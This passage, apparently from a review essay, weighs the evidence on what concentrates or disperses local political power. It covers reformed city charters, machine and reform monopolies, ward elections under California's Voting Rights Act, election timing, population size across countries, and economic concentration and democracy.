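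They then measured how well the facts about residents predicted taxes and spending, using the multiple correlation, R, which runs from 0, when the facts together predict nothing, to 1, when they predict perfectly. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Lineberry and Fowler (1982) recall that they were graduate students when they noticed that R was consistently higher in the unreformed cities, and that one of them remarked that the reformers would have wanted it that way.

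The makeup of a city's population predicted its taxes fairly well in unreformed cities and less well in reformed ones. Lineberry and Fowler concluded that reformed governments were less responsive to the social divisions in their populations. They formed this idea after noticing the pattern in their 200 cities, so the same cities couldn't serve as an independent test of it.

A lower R doesn't necessarily mean a less responsive government. Suppose every city, reformed or not, taxes $2 less per head for each extra percentage point of homeowners, and other influences typically push its taxes $20 above or below the amount this predicts. If the share of homeowners typically differs from the average by 10 points among unreformed cities but only 5 among reformed ones, the correlation will be −.71 among unreformed cities and −.45 among reformed ones, even though all the governments respond identically.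 Lineberry and Fowler knew of this problem and judged from the spread of their measures that it was unlikely to explain their result.

R also tends to be higher in smaller groups, such as Lyon's 39 communities, so comparing R between groups of different sizes requires correcting for this.

If the pattern is real, it is some evidence of concentrated power in reformed cities. Where a few businessmen choose the council, a city of poor renters and a city of homeowners may have similar budgets because similar people wrote them. But a manager who sets the street budget by miles of road would produce the same pattern, even if dozens of groups had a say in everything else. So would state laws that fix what a city must pay for. Lineberry and Fowler admitted that they had no systematic data on state rules about the form of city government.

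Policy can be responsive, in the sense of fitting the residents, even when power is concentrated in a few people. A boss who needs the votes of immigrant wards may hand out jobs and services roughly in proportion to those votes. His city's budget would then fit its population closely, though he decided nearly everything himself. To infer concentration from responsiveness, a researcher would also need something like Clark's interviews about who took part in particular decisions.

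The article drew a good deal of criticism. One reviewer wrote ten pages of objections, which Lineberry and Fowler call bitter, and Wolfinger, Dahl's defender, sent the journal a critical letter. Fifteen years later Lineberry and Fowler granted that some of the criticisms were well taken, but still thought the article "was right, even if sometimes for the wrong reasons".

### Cities that changed their charters

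Lineberry and Fowler compared cities at a single point in time, so their results can't rule out that reform passed more easily where a few people already had power.

The political scientist Jessica Trounstine describes a possible example in *Challenging the Machine-Reform Dichotomy*. A reform charter passed in Austin, Texas, in 1924 by 20 votes out of 4,906. Five of the seven wards rejected it, but the two wealthy wards voted for it three to one. The wealthy wards could evidently win a city-wide vote even before the new charter took effect.

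Incumbents may also adopt reform to protect their positions. *The Insulation of Local Governance from Black Electoral Power*, a working paper about northern cities during the Great Migration, when millions of Black southerners moved north, attributes the spread of city managers partly to local incumbents trying to weaken the effect of a changing electorate (circulated in Cambridge Charter Review Committee 2023). If this account is right, city managers are correlated with concentrated power partly because people who already had power adopted the reform to keep it.

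In *Urban Policy* (1980), David Morgan and John Pelissero tested whether taxes and spending changed after a city changed its form of government. They followed eleven cities that had made such a change over eleven years and compared them with eleven similar cities that had not. If the new charter mattered, the spending trend should shift around the date of the change only in the cities that adopted one. They needed the comparison cities because inflation or a new federal grant could shift the trend in every city in the same year. Contrary to their expectations, Morgan and Pelissero found that the change of government made virtually no difference to taxing or spending.

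This is a better design than a single snapshot, but it has two limits. First, with only eleven pairs, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about nine-tenths as large as the typical variation between pairs. Second, Morgan and Pelissero tested whether reform changed how much a city taxed and spent, while Lineberry and Fowler's more famous claim was about how closely those amounts followed the makeup of the population. A city could keep the same total budget and still become less responsive to its poorer wards.

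Carreri, Payson and Thompson (2023), in *When Progressives Took Power*, applied the same idea to 455 cities between 1900 and 1940, 186 of which adopted a manager or commission government. They compared the change in each reforming city with the change in cities that never reformed, weighting the unreformed cities so that, on average, they had followed the same path as the reformers before the reform.

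Without the weighting, reform seemed to widen the earnings gap between native-born residents and immigrants by about 1.4%. The weighting lowered that estimate to 0.7%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate fell because the gap had already been growing in the cities that later reformed, which is a measurable example of the time-order problem.

After a city reformed, turnout in its county dropped by 2.0 percentage points in congressional elections and 2.2 points in presidential ones, from averages of about 49% and 55%. The drop appeared at the first election after the reform and then grew. Without weighting, the estimated drops were 3.4 and 3.3 points, so about a third of the apparent effect had other causes.

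The true effect inside the cities was probably larger. If a city had half of its county's voters, and turnout elsewhere in the county didn't change, a 2-point fall in the county would mean a 4-point fall in the city. These were also national elections, and reforming city government might affect city elections more.

Carreri and colleagues found much smaller effects on earnings and city spending. They estimated earnings from people's occupations, ages and regions, since the census didn't ask about wages until 1940. By this measure, earnings rose by 0.6% for people in business occupations, but fell by 0.7% for people outside them and by 1.5% for Black residents. Total city spending rose by about 2%, though the data are consistent with anything from a 1% fall to a 6% rise. They also cite a study of cities that adopted managers in the 1980s and 1990s, where spending per head rose by just under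 8%. Neither result supports the idea that reform shrinks a city's budget.

The study also can't separate one reform from another. Of the cities that adopted a manager or commission, 76% had nonpartisan ballots by 1940. Carreri and colleagues looked into the history of 30 of the largest reformed cities, and in all but four, several reforms arrived together with a new progressive government. Their 2-point estimate is therefore the effect of a package that often included new registration rules, some of which would have reduced turnout under any charter.

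### Machines and reformers as monopolists

Lineberry and Fowler, like Clark and Lyon, compared cities by how reformed their governments were, while Trounstine compared them by whether those in power could lose an election. Her book *Political Monopolies in American Cities* (2008) argues that party machines and reformers both built long-lasting monopolies over city government, by different means.

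Trounstine (2006), in *Dominant Regimes and the Demise of Urban Democracy*, tests much of the argument on nine cities. She counts a city as dominated when a single organisation or faction controls nominations and election results for at least ten years. Machines dominated Chicago, Kansas City, New Haven, New York and Philadelphia, and reform groups dominated Austin, Dallas, San Antonio and San Jose. She estimates elsewhere that about 30% of the largest American cities went through something similar.

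The machines mostly relied on controlling public jobs and the people who ran elections. In Chicago, an independent candidate needed 60,000 to 70,000 signatures to get on the ballot, while a regular party's candidate needed 2,000 to 4,000. In 1931, the machine's founder, Anton Cermak, ran for mayor while controlling the election board, and the board threw out the petitions of all five minor candidates.

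The reformers preferred to write their advantages into law. Suffrage restrictions such as the poll tax and a literacy test left only 37% of Austin's adults eligible to vote in 1933. Reformers also cut the pay of elected officials and chose which outlying neighbourhoods to annex. Instead of parties they had slating groups, private associations that picked a list of candidates and paid for their campaign. San Antonio's Good Government League won 95% of 88 council races between 1955 and 1971, and in San Jose 72 of the 75 councillors elected between 1944 and 1967 belonged to the dominant coalition.

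San Jose's reformers abolished the city's wards in 1915, almost thirty years before their monopoly began. A reform family had by then bought two of the city's three newspapers, and it bought the third in 1942. The slating group took control two years later. At-large elections may have helped, but they weren't enough by themselves.

For seven of the nine cities, the periods of control were roughly these.

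| City | Who controlled it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Republican machine | 1860–1950 |
| Kansas City | Democratic machine | 1914–1939 |
| New York | Democratic machine (Tammany Hall) | 1918–1932 |
| Chicago | Democratic machine | 1931–1979 |
| Dallas | Reform slating group | 1931–1969, except 1935–1938 |
| San Jose | Reform slating group | 1944–1979 |
| San Antonio | Reform slating group | 1955 to the mid-1970s |

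In 1930, three of these seven cities had political monopolies, all of them machines. By 1965 there were four monopolies, three of them run by reformers. This may partly explain why Clark found such a strong link between reformed government and centralised decisions in the 1960s, when most of the old machines had gone and the reform regimes were at their height. Seven cities can't prove this, especially since Trounstine chose places that historians had already written a lot about, but they give good reason not to assume that the link Clark found holds in other periods.

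Trounstine compared each city's years of dominance with the years before and after. During dominance, the margin of victory was nearly 8 points larger, and an incumbent's chance of winning rose from 82% to 89% in reform cities and from 67% to 78% in machine cities. These results partly follow from her definition of dominance, since a faction that controls elections for a decade must win many of them.

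Her results for turnout and spending are more informative, because neither was part of the definition. Turnout was about 6 points lower during dominance, or 4 points lower after she allowed for the margin of victory and whether incumbents were running. The share of city budgets spent on roads, which developers wanted, was 2.4 points higher, and the share spent on the regime's core voters was 3.3 points higher. She measured spending on core voters by the city payroll for machines and by sanitation, which homeowners especially cared about, for reformers. The share for health and welfare was 6.4 points lower, but correcting for the similarity of budgets from one year to the next cuts that difference to about 3 points, which could be chance.

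Total spending per head was also lower during periods of dominance, by about 10% in machine cities and 15% in reform cities. Lineberry and Fowler had linked low taxes and spending to reform, but Trounstine's figures suggest that a secure monopoly of either kind may spend less.

New Haven, Dahl's example of dispersed power, is one of Trounstine's machine cities. She includes Mayor Lee's redevelopment among the projects that rewarded a machine's supporters and city elites at the expense of others, and quotes Wolfinger's estimate that it displaced 25,000 residents. Dahl and Trounstine could both be right, because a party might win every election for decades while one group gets its way on schools and another on highways. Her definition covers control of elected office, which is only part of what Hunter and Dahl meant by power.

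The claim that reform concentrates power is therefore too broad. Trounstine's evidence supports the narrower claim that at-large seats, nonpartisan ballots and restrictions on voting can help a group that already has an advantage keep it. Chicago had a political monopoly without following the reformers' plan, and San Jose had at-large elections for decades before it had a monopoly. The index of reform measures which tools a city's rules make available, but a boss in a city with few of these tools may use others.

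### Wards, managers and election dates

Stronger evidence on single rules comes from cases where someone outside the city forced a change. The best known is the California Voting Rights Act of 2001, passed when 449 of the state's 476 cities elected their councils at large (Collingwood and Long 2021, *Can States Promote Minority Representation?*). A plaintiff who shows that voting is racially polarised can force a city or school board to switch to wards. The city or board must also pay all the legal fees, even if it settles out of court, so the threat of a lawsuit is usually enough to make it switch.

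*At-Large Elections and Minority Representation in Local Government* (Abott and Magazinnik 2020) studies the school boards. Civil rights lawyers listed 346 districts that met their criteria, including a population at least 15% Latino and a board less Latino than the district. The lawyers sued or sent a threatening letter to only 24 of these, mainly because they couldn't find residents elsewhere who were willing to be plaintiffs. Before the switch, Latino candidates had done about equally well in the 24 districts and the other 322, so the comparison is a good one.

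On average, the switch had no effect on the share of seats that Latino candidates won, but the effect varied by district. In segregated districts, the estimated effect was −0.71 plus 2.54 times the Latino share of eligible voters. That is a gain of 31 percentage points at a 40% share and a loss of 20 points at a 20% share, with the sign changing at about 28%. In districts with more than 13,700 pupils, the gain at a 40% share was 47 points. Abott and Magazinnik found no evidence of a gain in small or less segregated districts.

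This makes sense because a minority must be a majority in some ward to win a seat there. The exact numbers are less certain because the segregated group includes only about twelve of the districts that the lawyers forced to change. Latino candidates seemed to gain even more on boards that switched without a direct threat. Where the Latino share was 40%, they won an estimated 71% of seats instead of 29%. The estimated gain was statistically significant only where that share was 40% or more.

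For city councils the effect looks smaller. The MIT Election Lab reports that Collingwood and Long put the increase in minority representation at 10 percent, and at 20 percent in cities with large Latino populations. Councils average about six seats, so an increase of 10 percent may be less than one seat. In 2016 the Rose Institute, a research centre on California government, found that a few cities accounted for most of the Latino gains (Rose Institute 2025). The ACLU of Southern California, which supports the act, reports in *Securing Fair Representation in California* (2025) that the act had led more than 600 local governments to adopt wards by September 2025.

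Winning a seat does not guarantee power over decisions. Abott and Magazinnik found no effect of the switch on school finances or pupils' results, though they had only a few years of data. Hankinson and Magazinnik's *The Supply-Equity Trade-Off* did find an effect on housing. After the act pushed more than 100 cities into district elections, those cities permitted less new multifamily housing. One plausible reason is that a ward councillor answers to the neighbours of a proposed apartment block, while an at-large councillor answers to the whole city. If so, wards disperse power in the form of vetoes, and some people who need apartments are worse off.

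Evidence on whether wards change policy in general is mixed. Stone and Tucker, in *Variation in Structural Home Rule*, review one study in which cities with district elections spent more per person. They also cite a 2014 study by Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw, in which a city's policies depended far more on its citizens' political views than on how it elected its council. The 2014 finding is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Lineberry and Fowler's claim, since at-large elections were one of the three features in their definition of reform.

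The effect of managers is now harder to study because the two forms of government have grown more alike. Frederickson, Logan and Wood report in *Municipal Reform in Mayor-Council Cities* (2003) that 24% of mayor-council cities had a professional chief administrator in 1972, and more than half did by the end of the century. The mayor alone chose this official in only 11% of these cities. Cities with managers, in turn, were adding directly elected mayors and ward seats. The old index would now put many cities in the middle. Carreri and colleagues cite an estimate that turnout in California is still 6 to 8 points higher in mayor-council cities than in cities with a manager, but it compares different cities and so has the same weakness as the studies of the 1960s.

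None of these studies gives a comparable estimate for nonpartisan ballots alone. Carreri and colleagues came closest by testing whether reform had different effects in cities that had adopted nonpartisan ballots by 1940, and they found no difference.

Election dates can also affect who votes. Trounstine notes that San Jose held its elections in late winter and early spring, when most farm workers were away. In 1939 the city had about 3,000 permanent agricultural workers and about 40,000 at harvest. In *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011), the political scientist Sarah Anzia studied off-cycle elections, those held on different dates from national ones. Fewer people vote in them, so a group whose members always vote has more influence. She found that school districts with off-cycle elections paid experienced teachers over 3% more than districts that voted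 on the national date. In a later article, she found that when Texas made about a fifth of its school districts move to the national date, turnout rose sharply and teachers got smaller raises.

Teachers and their unions benefited in Anzia's studies, while businessmen and homeowners benefited in San Jose, so a low-turnout election seems to favour whichever group is best organised. Even 3% is a modest effect on one budget item, and doesn't show that unions controlled school boards in general.

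### Does party competition disperse power?

There is little direct evidence on party competition. Walton found that power tended to be more dispersed in towns with competing parties, but his sample was small, and part of that relation may come from counting the same political fights as both party competition and dispersed power. Studies with better designs have mostly measured turnout, seats and budgets rather than who took part in decisions or who prevailed.

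Trounstine comes closest to testing the idea, and she reverses the cause and effect. She chose not to use the closeness of elections to identify dominant regimes, because lopsided results are "the result of dominance, not the cause". An organisation first gets control of nominations, jobs or voting rules, and then elections stop being close. An incumbent may also win easily by being popular, without any organisation.

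Her theory does allow competition to have its own effects. When a safe coalition drops the groups it doesn't need, those groups stop voting, which makes the coalition safer still. If that is right, competition and dispersed power reinforce each other, and a correlation between them can't show which came first.

Trounstine's turnout figures, which compare neighbourhoods in the regime's coalition with neighbourhoods it ignored, give slight evidence that closer elections went with more participation even while the monopoly lasted. In San Jose, the average margin of victory fell from 59% in 1958 to 12% in 1962, with the same group in charge throughout, and turnout in the ignored neighbourhoods rose from 20% to 27% of registered voters. In Chicago, the margin fell from 43% in 1959 to 11% in 1963, and turnout in the ignored wards rose from 49% to 61%. Trounstine herself thinks turnout wasn't particularly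 responsive to the margin, and two pairs of elections can't settle the question.

In both cities the regime survived the close election. The ignored neighbourhoods voted in larger numbers and still got little. San Jose's Mayfair district, a Latino neighbourhood, flooded in 1952, 1955, 1958 and 1962, but the water district didn't apply to protect it until 1979, the year the coalition collapsed. This fits better with competition mattering once officeholders could lose than with power dispersing a little more for each point the margin narrowed.

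Electoral rules can also create competition. In Abott and Magazinnik's large school districts, the switch to ward elections raised the share of races with at least one Latino candidate by 48 points where the Latino share of eligible voters was 40%. A shortage of plaintiffs, rather than local politics, largely decided which boards had to switch, so this is good evidence that the rule change caused the increase. But these were contests between individual candidates, and having more candidates doesn't necessarily lead to an organised opposition that could take over the board.

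Recent work on parties still mostly looks at elections. *Machine Monopoly Politics in Nassau County, NY*, a 2025 article, uses twenty years of election results from three New York counties to examine how far a single party behaves like a monopolist in town politics. Election returns can identify towns where one party never loses, but to learn whether power is more dispersed in the other towns, researchers would still have to trace who prevailed on zoning, contracts and schools, preferably in the same towns before and after an opposition party became a serious threat.

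## From the 1980s to now: size, economic concentration and outside ownership

By the early 1980s, few researchers were still comparing dozens of cities to find out who ran them. Interviewing leaders in fifty cities was slow and expensive, and sociologists who studied elites had largely turned to national networks, such as the ties between people who sit on several companies' boards. In *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories*, Domhoff blames the decline on public-choice theory, which treats politicians as responding to voters much as shops respond to customers. The political scientist Paul Peterson argued along these lines in *City Limits* (1981) that cities have to compete for residents and investment. He accepted that Hunter had found the people who handled development, but thought competition between cities drove it, which would mean it hardly matters who those people are. Domhoff complains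 that researchers could then confirm the theory with government statistics "without having to leave our offices". But he is a declared opponent of the theory, and the older research also had problems, since researchers in the 1970s still disagreed about whether size mattered.

Domhoff prefers the theory of growth coalitions, which the sociologist Harvey Molotch set out in 1976 as the "growth machine" model. As Domhoff describes it, a successful local elite attracts factories, offices, defence contracts and universities. These bring workers who need houses and shops, and the rising population makes land more valuable. Larry Lyon, whose thesis had replicated two earlier comparisons of communities, tested the model with Lawrence Felice, M. Ray Perryman and Stephen Parker in *Community Power and Population Increase* (1981). They reported support for the model, finding that population growth was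 associated with the power of local business.

Lyon and his co-authors treated population as a result of who held power, while most earlier researchers had treated it as a cause. Suppose two cities each have 100,000 people in 1950. A growth coalition runs the first, which grows 2% a year. Power is dispersed in the second, which grows 0.5% a year. By 1970 they have about 149,000 and 110,000 people. A researcher who compares them in 1970 will find more concentrated power in the larger city, even though size had no effect on power. If this happens often, it could hide a real tendency for size to disperse power, and it may be one reason Walton found no clear relation.

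Logan and Crowder (2002), in *Political Regimes and Suburban Growth, 1980-1990*, used a survey of community leaders in nearly 300 suburbs and found that pro-growth coalitions were by far the most common type of political regime. These coalitions were less likely to dominate higher-status suburbs. A pro-growth coalition isn't necessarily a small closed group, since it could include unions, shopkeepers and most homeowners if they all want a new office park.

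### Population size across countries

The largest body of evidence on size concerns countries. Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger (2018), in *A general theory of power concentration*, compared most of the world's sovereign states, with data going back to the nineteenth century, and concluded that power is less concentrated in more populous ones. They describe power as dispersed horizontally when institutions at the same level can check each other, as a president, two legislative chambers and a constitutional court may do, and vertically when regional and local governments have powers of their own.

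A 2016 draft of the article used nineteen measures. Six are mainly vertical, such as whether a country is federal and what share of public revenue lower levels of government collect. Twelve are mainly horizontal, such as whether courts can strike down laws and the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties. The last is the share of the population living in the capital city.

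They regressed each measure on the logarithm of population, so that doubling from 1 million people to 2 million counts as much as doubling from 50 million to 100 million. They controlled for income, urbanisation, legal tradition, religion, region and several other things. In these main tests, larger countries had more dispersed power on all nineteen measures, and every result was significant at the 10% level.

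They then repeated the analysis in nine other ways. Without any controls, every result was in the expected direction and all but four were significant. When they related power to population fifty years earlier, which makes it less likely that power had shaped population, 13 of the 16 possible tests were significant. They judged the effects modest but not trivial, and found no other factor, including income and democracy, that predicted concentration as consistently.

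If population had no effect, each measure would still point in the expected direction half the time. If the measures were also independent, all nineteen would do so by chance about once in 500,000 attempts. But they overlap a lot. A federal country will almost always have regional elections, for example, and a legislature with many parties is more likely to have several parties able to block a law. The nineteen measures therefore amount to fewer than nineteen separate tests, though the exact number is unknown.

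The capital-city measure has a different problem. Population is part of the measure it is supposed to predict, so some relation between them is almost guaranteed. A country of 400,000 people with 100,000 in its capital has a quarter of its population there, while a country of 100 million would need a capital of 25 million to match it. Without this measure, eighteen others would still show a relation in the same direction.

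Gerring and colleagues also tried to rule out reverse causation with instrumental variables, which affect the supposed cause but have no other connection with the outcome. Using them isolates the part of the cause that the outcome can't have produced. The instruments were territory and the share of land that is arable, which together account for 75% of the variation in population. All the estimates again had the expected direction, but seven were not significant.

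The method works only if land area affects the concentration of power solely through population, and this is doubtful. A government may let provinces run themselves because they are far away, even if few people live there. Gerring and colleagues reviewed five earlier studies, each covering between 39 and 66 countries, and found that territory predicted dispersed power in four of six analyses and population in only two. They answer that population generally predicts it better than territory in their own, larger sample. The problem matters less for towns, because almost everyone lives close enough to city hall to be governed from it.

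### Why scale might disperse power

The published article gives two mechanisms, heterogeneity and trust. Larger populations tend to contain more languages, religions, industries and ways of life, so a single rule made at the centre suits fewer people. Rulers also know less about local conditions and have to rely on subordinates who know more. They can benefit from that knowledge only by letting the subordinates make some decisions.

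According to the argument about trust, people generally trust nearby governments more than distant ones. A group that fears the central government may refuse to pay taxes or threaten to leave. A ruler can promise to treat the group well, but one with unlimited power can break the promise. Giving the group its own regional government or a veto in the legislature makes the promise more believable.

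In the 1960s, by contrast, researchers mainly argued that bigger towns had more organised groups and more specialised leaders. Towns can gain both without changing any rules. Gerring and colleagues describe pressures on rulers to share power, which show up in constitutions, elections and budgets. The threat of secession is also much weaker in a city, although a neighbourhood may resist annexation or try to incorporate separately.

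In "Concentration", a chapter of their book *Population and Politics*, Gerring and Veenendaal (2020) make the same case, and most of their analyses support it. The book covers participation and how strongly parties contest elections in separate chapters. This is useful because earlier research had linked larger populations with less participation and less satisfaction with democracy, even though their institutions divide power more.

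The same thing could happen in cities. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 40 active groups of 50 members each, with no overlap, so 20% of residents belong to one. A city of 500,000 has 400 such groups, so 4% of its residents belong to one. By Clark's measure, which counts the groups involved in decisions, power would probably be more dispersed in the city, even though a smaller share of its residents took part.

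### Do cities show the same pattern?

Only a few of the results in the 2016 draft concern places smaller than countries. Gerring and colleagues compared American states, counties and cities, controlling for factors such as income, urbanisation and racial makeup. Their city estimates compare cities within the same county, which removes differences between states such as Texas and Massachusetts, but not between an old port and the new suburb next to it.

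The table converts some of their coefficients into the effect of doubling a place's population.

| What counts as more dispersed power | Places compared | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|
| Cities do more of the combined city and county spending | About 2,600 counties | Up by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| The chief executive, usually a mayor, can veto council decisions | About 7,500 cities | Odds up by about 16% |
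| The chief executive has a term limit | About 7,500 cities | Odds up by about 38% |
| The city has a mayor and council instead of a manager or commission | Cities of more than 50,000 people | Odds up by about 30% |

A 16% increase in the odds is fairly small. If a city had a 50% chance of giving its mayor a veto, doubling its population would raise the chance to about 54%. But cities differ in size by much more than a factor of two. Going from 50,000 people to 800,000 means doubling four times, which would raise the chance from 50% to about 64%.

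These results fit the general claim about size, but they are about formal rules. A veto stops the council from acting alone, but it also lets one person block a majority. Chicago has a mayor and council, yet the same party machine controlled its elections for almost fifty years. Clark's interviewers asked who had taken part in particular decisions, which is closer to what community power researchers meant by dispersed power. Gerring and colleagues cite his study of 51 cities as some support for their thesis, but note the small sample.

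Size and reform are also hard to separate. Clark and Lyon treated a city's form of government as a possible cause of concentrated power, but in the 2016 draft, having a mayor and council is a sign of dispersed power. Perhaps large cities are more likely to keep a mayor and ward councillors, who bring more groups into decisions. If so, size disperses power partly through the form of government, and a researcher who controlled for reform would remove that part of the effect and underestimate how much size matters.

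Gerring and colleagues think it unlikely that concentrated power changes the size of cities, since large numbers of people would have to move because of how a city was governed. The growth-machine model suggests a more direct route, because people move for jobs and a united business elite may be better at attracting employers. The growth result that Lyon and his co-authors reported in 1981 is therefore a reason to doubt that the causation runs only from size to power. However, an effect of power on size would tend to weaken the relation that Gerring and colleagues found, so it doesn't give them a false positive.

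Research on Boston suggests that a large city can have many political participants and still favour one kind of outcome. Berry, Portney and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Interest Groups in City Politics*, found many citizen groups and neighbourhood associations in local politics, with business organisations making up a much smaller proportion of groups than in Washington. In Boston they found a clear bias towards helping large development projects go ahead, but had difficulty detecting a unified elite that dominated the city. A researcher who counted participants would call this dispersed power, but if developers nearly always won on land, at least that part would resemble what Hunter described.

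Population may matter less than where a government gets its money. Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling* (2026) describes a *Science Advances* study of 40 archaeological cases from 31 premodern societies, which found that population was only weakly related to the concentration of power. Rulers who relied on broad internal taxes tended to share power more than those who could monopolise a source of revenue such as mines, long-distance trade or forced labour. Ancient states are not a direct guide to politics in modern Ohio, but a town that gets most of its taxes from one mill also depends on a narrow source of revenue. Its council has a reason to listen to the mill first, whatever the town's population.

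### Voting and protest where a few firms dominate

Blanchard and Matthews (2006), in *The Configuration of Local Economic Power and Civic Participation*, tested whether people participate less in public life where a few corporate establishments or industries dominate the local economy. They expected a concentrated economy to produce a monolithic power structure, in which the corporation's needs override those of residents, who would then see little point in participating.

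One study combined the 2000 Social Capital Benchmark Survey, which asked nearly 30,000 Americans about their civic lives, with County Business Patterns, the Census Bureau's count of workplaces and jobs by industry. People took less part in elections and protested less where the local economy was more concentrated.

If people had stopped voting only because they thought elections were rigged in the company's favour, some of them might have turned to protest. Apparently too few did so to raise the level of protest. But fear, resignation and contentment would all produce this pattern. A worker who keeps quiet because he has a mortgage and only one possible employer looks the same in these data as one who is happy with the company and the town.

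Blanchard and Matthews also didn't measure who held power. They argue that the economy affects participation through a monolithic power structure, but their data cover only the economy and participation. Something else could connect the two. For example, residents of one-industry towns may have less schooling, and people with less schooling vote less wherever they live. Researchers can control for a respondent's education, but it is harder to control for the effect on a town when most of the people with degrees have left.

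The number of interviews also overstates the evidence, because everyone in a county has the same score for economic concentration. Suppose researchers interview 600 people in each of 40 counties, and the answers of two people from the same county correlate at only .02. For estimating the effect of something that varies only between counties, those 24,000 interviews give about as much information as 1,850 independent ones. Having only 40 counties also limits how many other county characteristics a researcher can control for.

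If Blanchard and Matthews are right that economic concentration lowers turnout, it may help a small group stay in charge, because fewer people vote against it. The political monopolies Trounstine describes also benefited from low turnout. But the San Jose reformers she studied got low turnout largely through election rules and slating, so it isn't a reliable sign of a dominant employer.

### Banks and democracy in 120 countries

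In *Enemy of the (democratic) state*, Katic and Mizruchi asked a related question about countries. They used Dahl's idea that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful. Large corporations have resources, and a few of them can coordinate more easily than many, so Katic and Mizruchi expected countries with more concentrated economies to be less democratic.

They measured concentration by the share of a country's commercial bank assets held by its three largest banks. A score of 0.60 means those three banks hold 60% of the assets. They chose banks mainly because data were available for many countries, and partly because banks control credit and have often linked other companies through shared directors. They measured democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 (autocracy) to 10 (democracy) and reflects how a country chooses its leaders, what limits them and how openly people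 can compete for power.

The main analysis covers 120 countries from 1988 to 2010, with 1,747 observations, each one country in one year. It compares each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences such as geography or colonial history can't produce the result. It also controls for income, growth, inequality, natural resources, literacy, conflict, trade and the previous year's democracy score.

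The estimated coefficient for bank concentration is −0.779. If the top three banks' share rises from 40% to 60%, the predicted democracy score the next year is about 0.16 points lower on a scale with a range of 20 points. If 80% of a change in democracy carried over each year (an illustrative figure), the fall would eventually build up to about 0.8 points. The coefficient only just passes the usual significance test (t = −2.0).

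Results with other measures were mixed. An index based on every bank's share of assets, rather than only the top three's, also had a significant negative effect. The effects of concentration among the three largest manufacturing firms and of two other researchers' measures of bank concentration were negative but insignificant. Katic and Mizruchi note that these three tests had far fewer observations, between 278 and 759. When they filled gaps in the data by interpolation and dropped most of the controls, the three results became marginally significant. However, interpolated years add little new information because they are calculated from the years around them.

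### Does concentration reduce democracy, or the reverse?

Autocrats might prefer an economy with a few big firms because it is easier to control. They may also hand out monopolies to their friends. Katic and Mizruchi address this possibility in several ways.

Controlling for last year's democracy score keeps countries that were already autocratic from producing the result simply by having concentrated banks. It doesn't rule out that a government planning to become more autocratic took over the banks first, in which case its plans would have caused both the concentration and the later loss of democracy.

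They also ran the analysis in both directions with lags of one to ten years. Concentration predicted lower democracy at every lag. Democracy also predicted lower concentration, but this effect began to lose significance after about six years. This difference in timing is some evidence that concentration affects democracy.

Their claim that concentration affects democracy much more than the reverse is based on a misleading comparison between moving bank concentration from 0 to 100% and moving democracy by a single point. A fairer comparison uses a typical difference in each, which is 19.5 percentage points for concentration and 5.8 points for democracy. A rise of that size in concentration goes with a fall in democracy of about 0.02 to 0.07 standard deviations, and a rise of that size in democracy goes with a fall in concentration of about 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations. These figures are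 rough because the published coefficients are rounded, but they give no reason to think that the reverse effect is smaller.

The last check uses inflation as an instrument for bank concentration. Katic and Mizruchi find it reassuring that inflation has almost no correlation with democracy in their data, which is odd. If inflation raised concentration and concentration lowered democracy, inflation should be related to democracy. In the simplest version of the method, the estimated effect is the instrument's relation to the outcome divided by its relation to the supposed cause. Their estimate is significantly negative only when the model includes the other variables. They call the instrument imperfect and the result suggestive, which seems about right.

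History has examples of business concentration affecting democracy and of the reverse. In South Korea, the 100 largest firms had 46.2% of manufacturing sales in 1981, when the democracy score was −5. By 1987 their share had fallen to 38.5% and the score had risen to 1, and by 1998 the score was 8. Katic and Mizruchi use this to illustrate that weaker business concentration can help democracy. But the big business groups had borrowed from state-controlled banks and paid off politicians since the 1960s, so the regime and the firms had helped build each other.

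*Can Capitalism Save Democracy?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that cause runs in the opposite direction. It holds that an independent private sector funds opposition parties and civil society, and that the state taking over business threatens democracy more directly than business taking over the state. Either kind of takeover would make concentrated economies less democratic on average, so the average can't show which kind is more common.

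### Very large firms, wealth and small places

Basihos (2025), in *(Market) power is (political) power! The pressure of declining competition on democracy*, measured economic power by markups, meaning how far firms' prices exceed their costs. Across 80 countries from 1990 to 2019, more market power went with less democracy. In her summary on ProMarket, a website about competition and politics, she adds that the top 5% of firms by revenue accounted for almost all of the effect. Markup increases across all firms had no visible effect on democracy.

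A town with ten equal industries can score high on an index of diversification even if one industry consists of a single huge employer and the other nine of small shops. If Basihos's pattern holds locally, the size of the largest firm should predict concentrated power better than the spread of jobs over industries. That might be another reason Walton found no clear relation between economic diversity and concentrated power, though nobody in the 1960s could test it on samples of that size.

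The sociologist Manuel Schechtl has compared democratic backsliding in all 50 American states. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, he discusses his finding that backsliding went with concentrated wealth in combination with partisan politics. Concentrated wealth differs from a concentrated economy, since a state may have thousands of firms, most of them owned by a few families. With only 50 states, it is also difficult to separate the effect of wealth from those of region and party.

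A low democracy score for a country is also not the same thing as concentrated power in a town. Polity scores whole countries, so Atlanta and New Haven would have had the same score every year, and that score can't show whether a banker and a publisher in one city privately decided on a new hospital. Katic and Mizruchi also found marginally significant evidence that the effect of concentration was weaker in richer countries, which makes it riskier to apply their average to the United States. Mizruchi has argued elsewhere that American democracy worked better in the three decades after the Second World War, when large corporations were fairly united, than it has since.

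### When the owners live elsewhere

These measures of banks and markups don't show where a firm's owners live. Charles Tolbert, Thomas Lyson and Michael Irwin came closer to showing this in *Local Capitalism, Civic Engagement, and Socioeconomic Well-Being* (1998), a study of American communities. They treated businesses such as small manufacturers and family farms as signs of a locally rooted economy, and associations and churches as signs of civic engagement. Places with more of both tended to be better off, with less poverty, for example.

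Causation may partly run in the other direction, since a prosperous county can support more small businesses and clubs. Small firms are also not necessarily locally owned. A corporation in another state can own a workshop with fifteen employees, while a local family can own a plant with a thousand. Like Mills and Ulmer's comparison of paired cities, these results concern how well people lived, not who ran the town.

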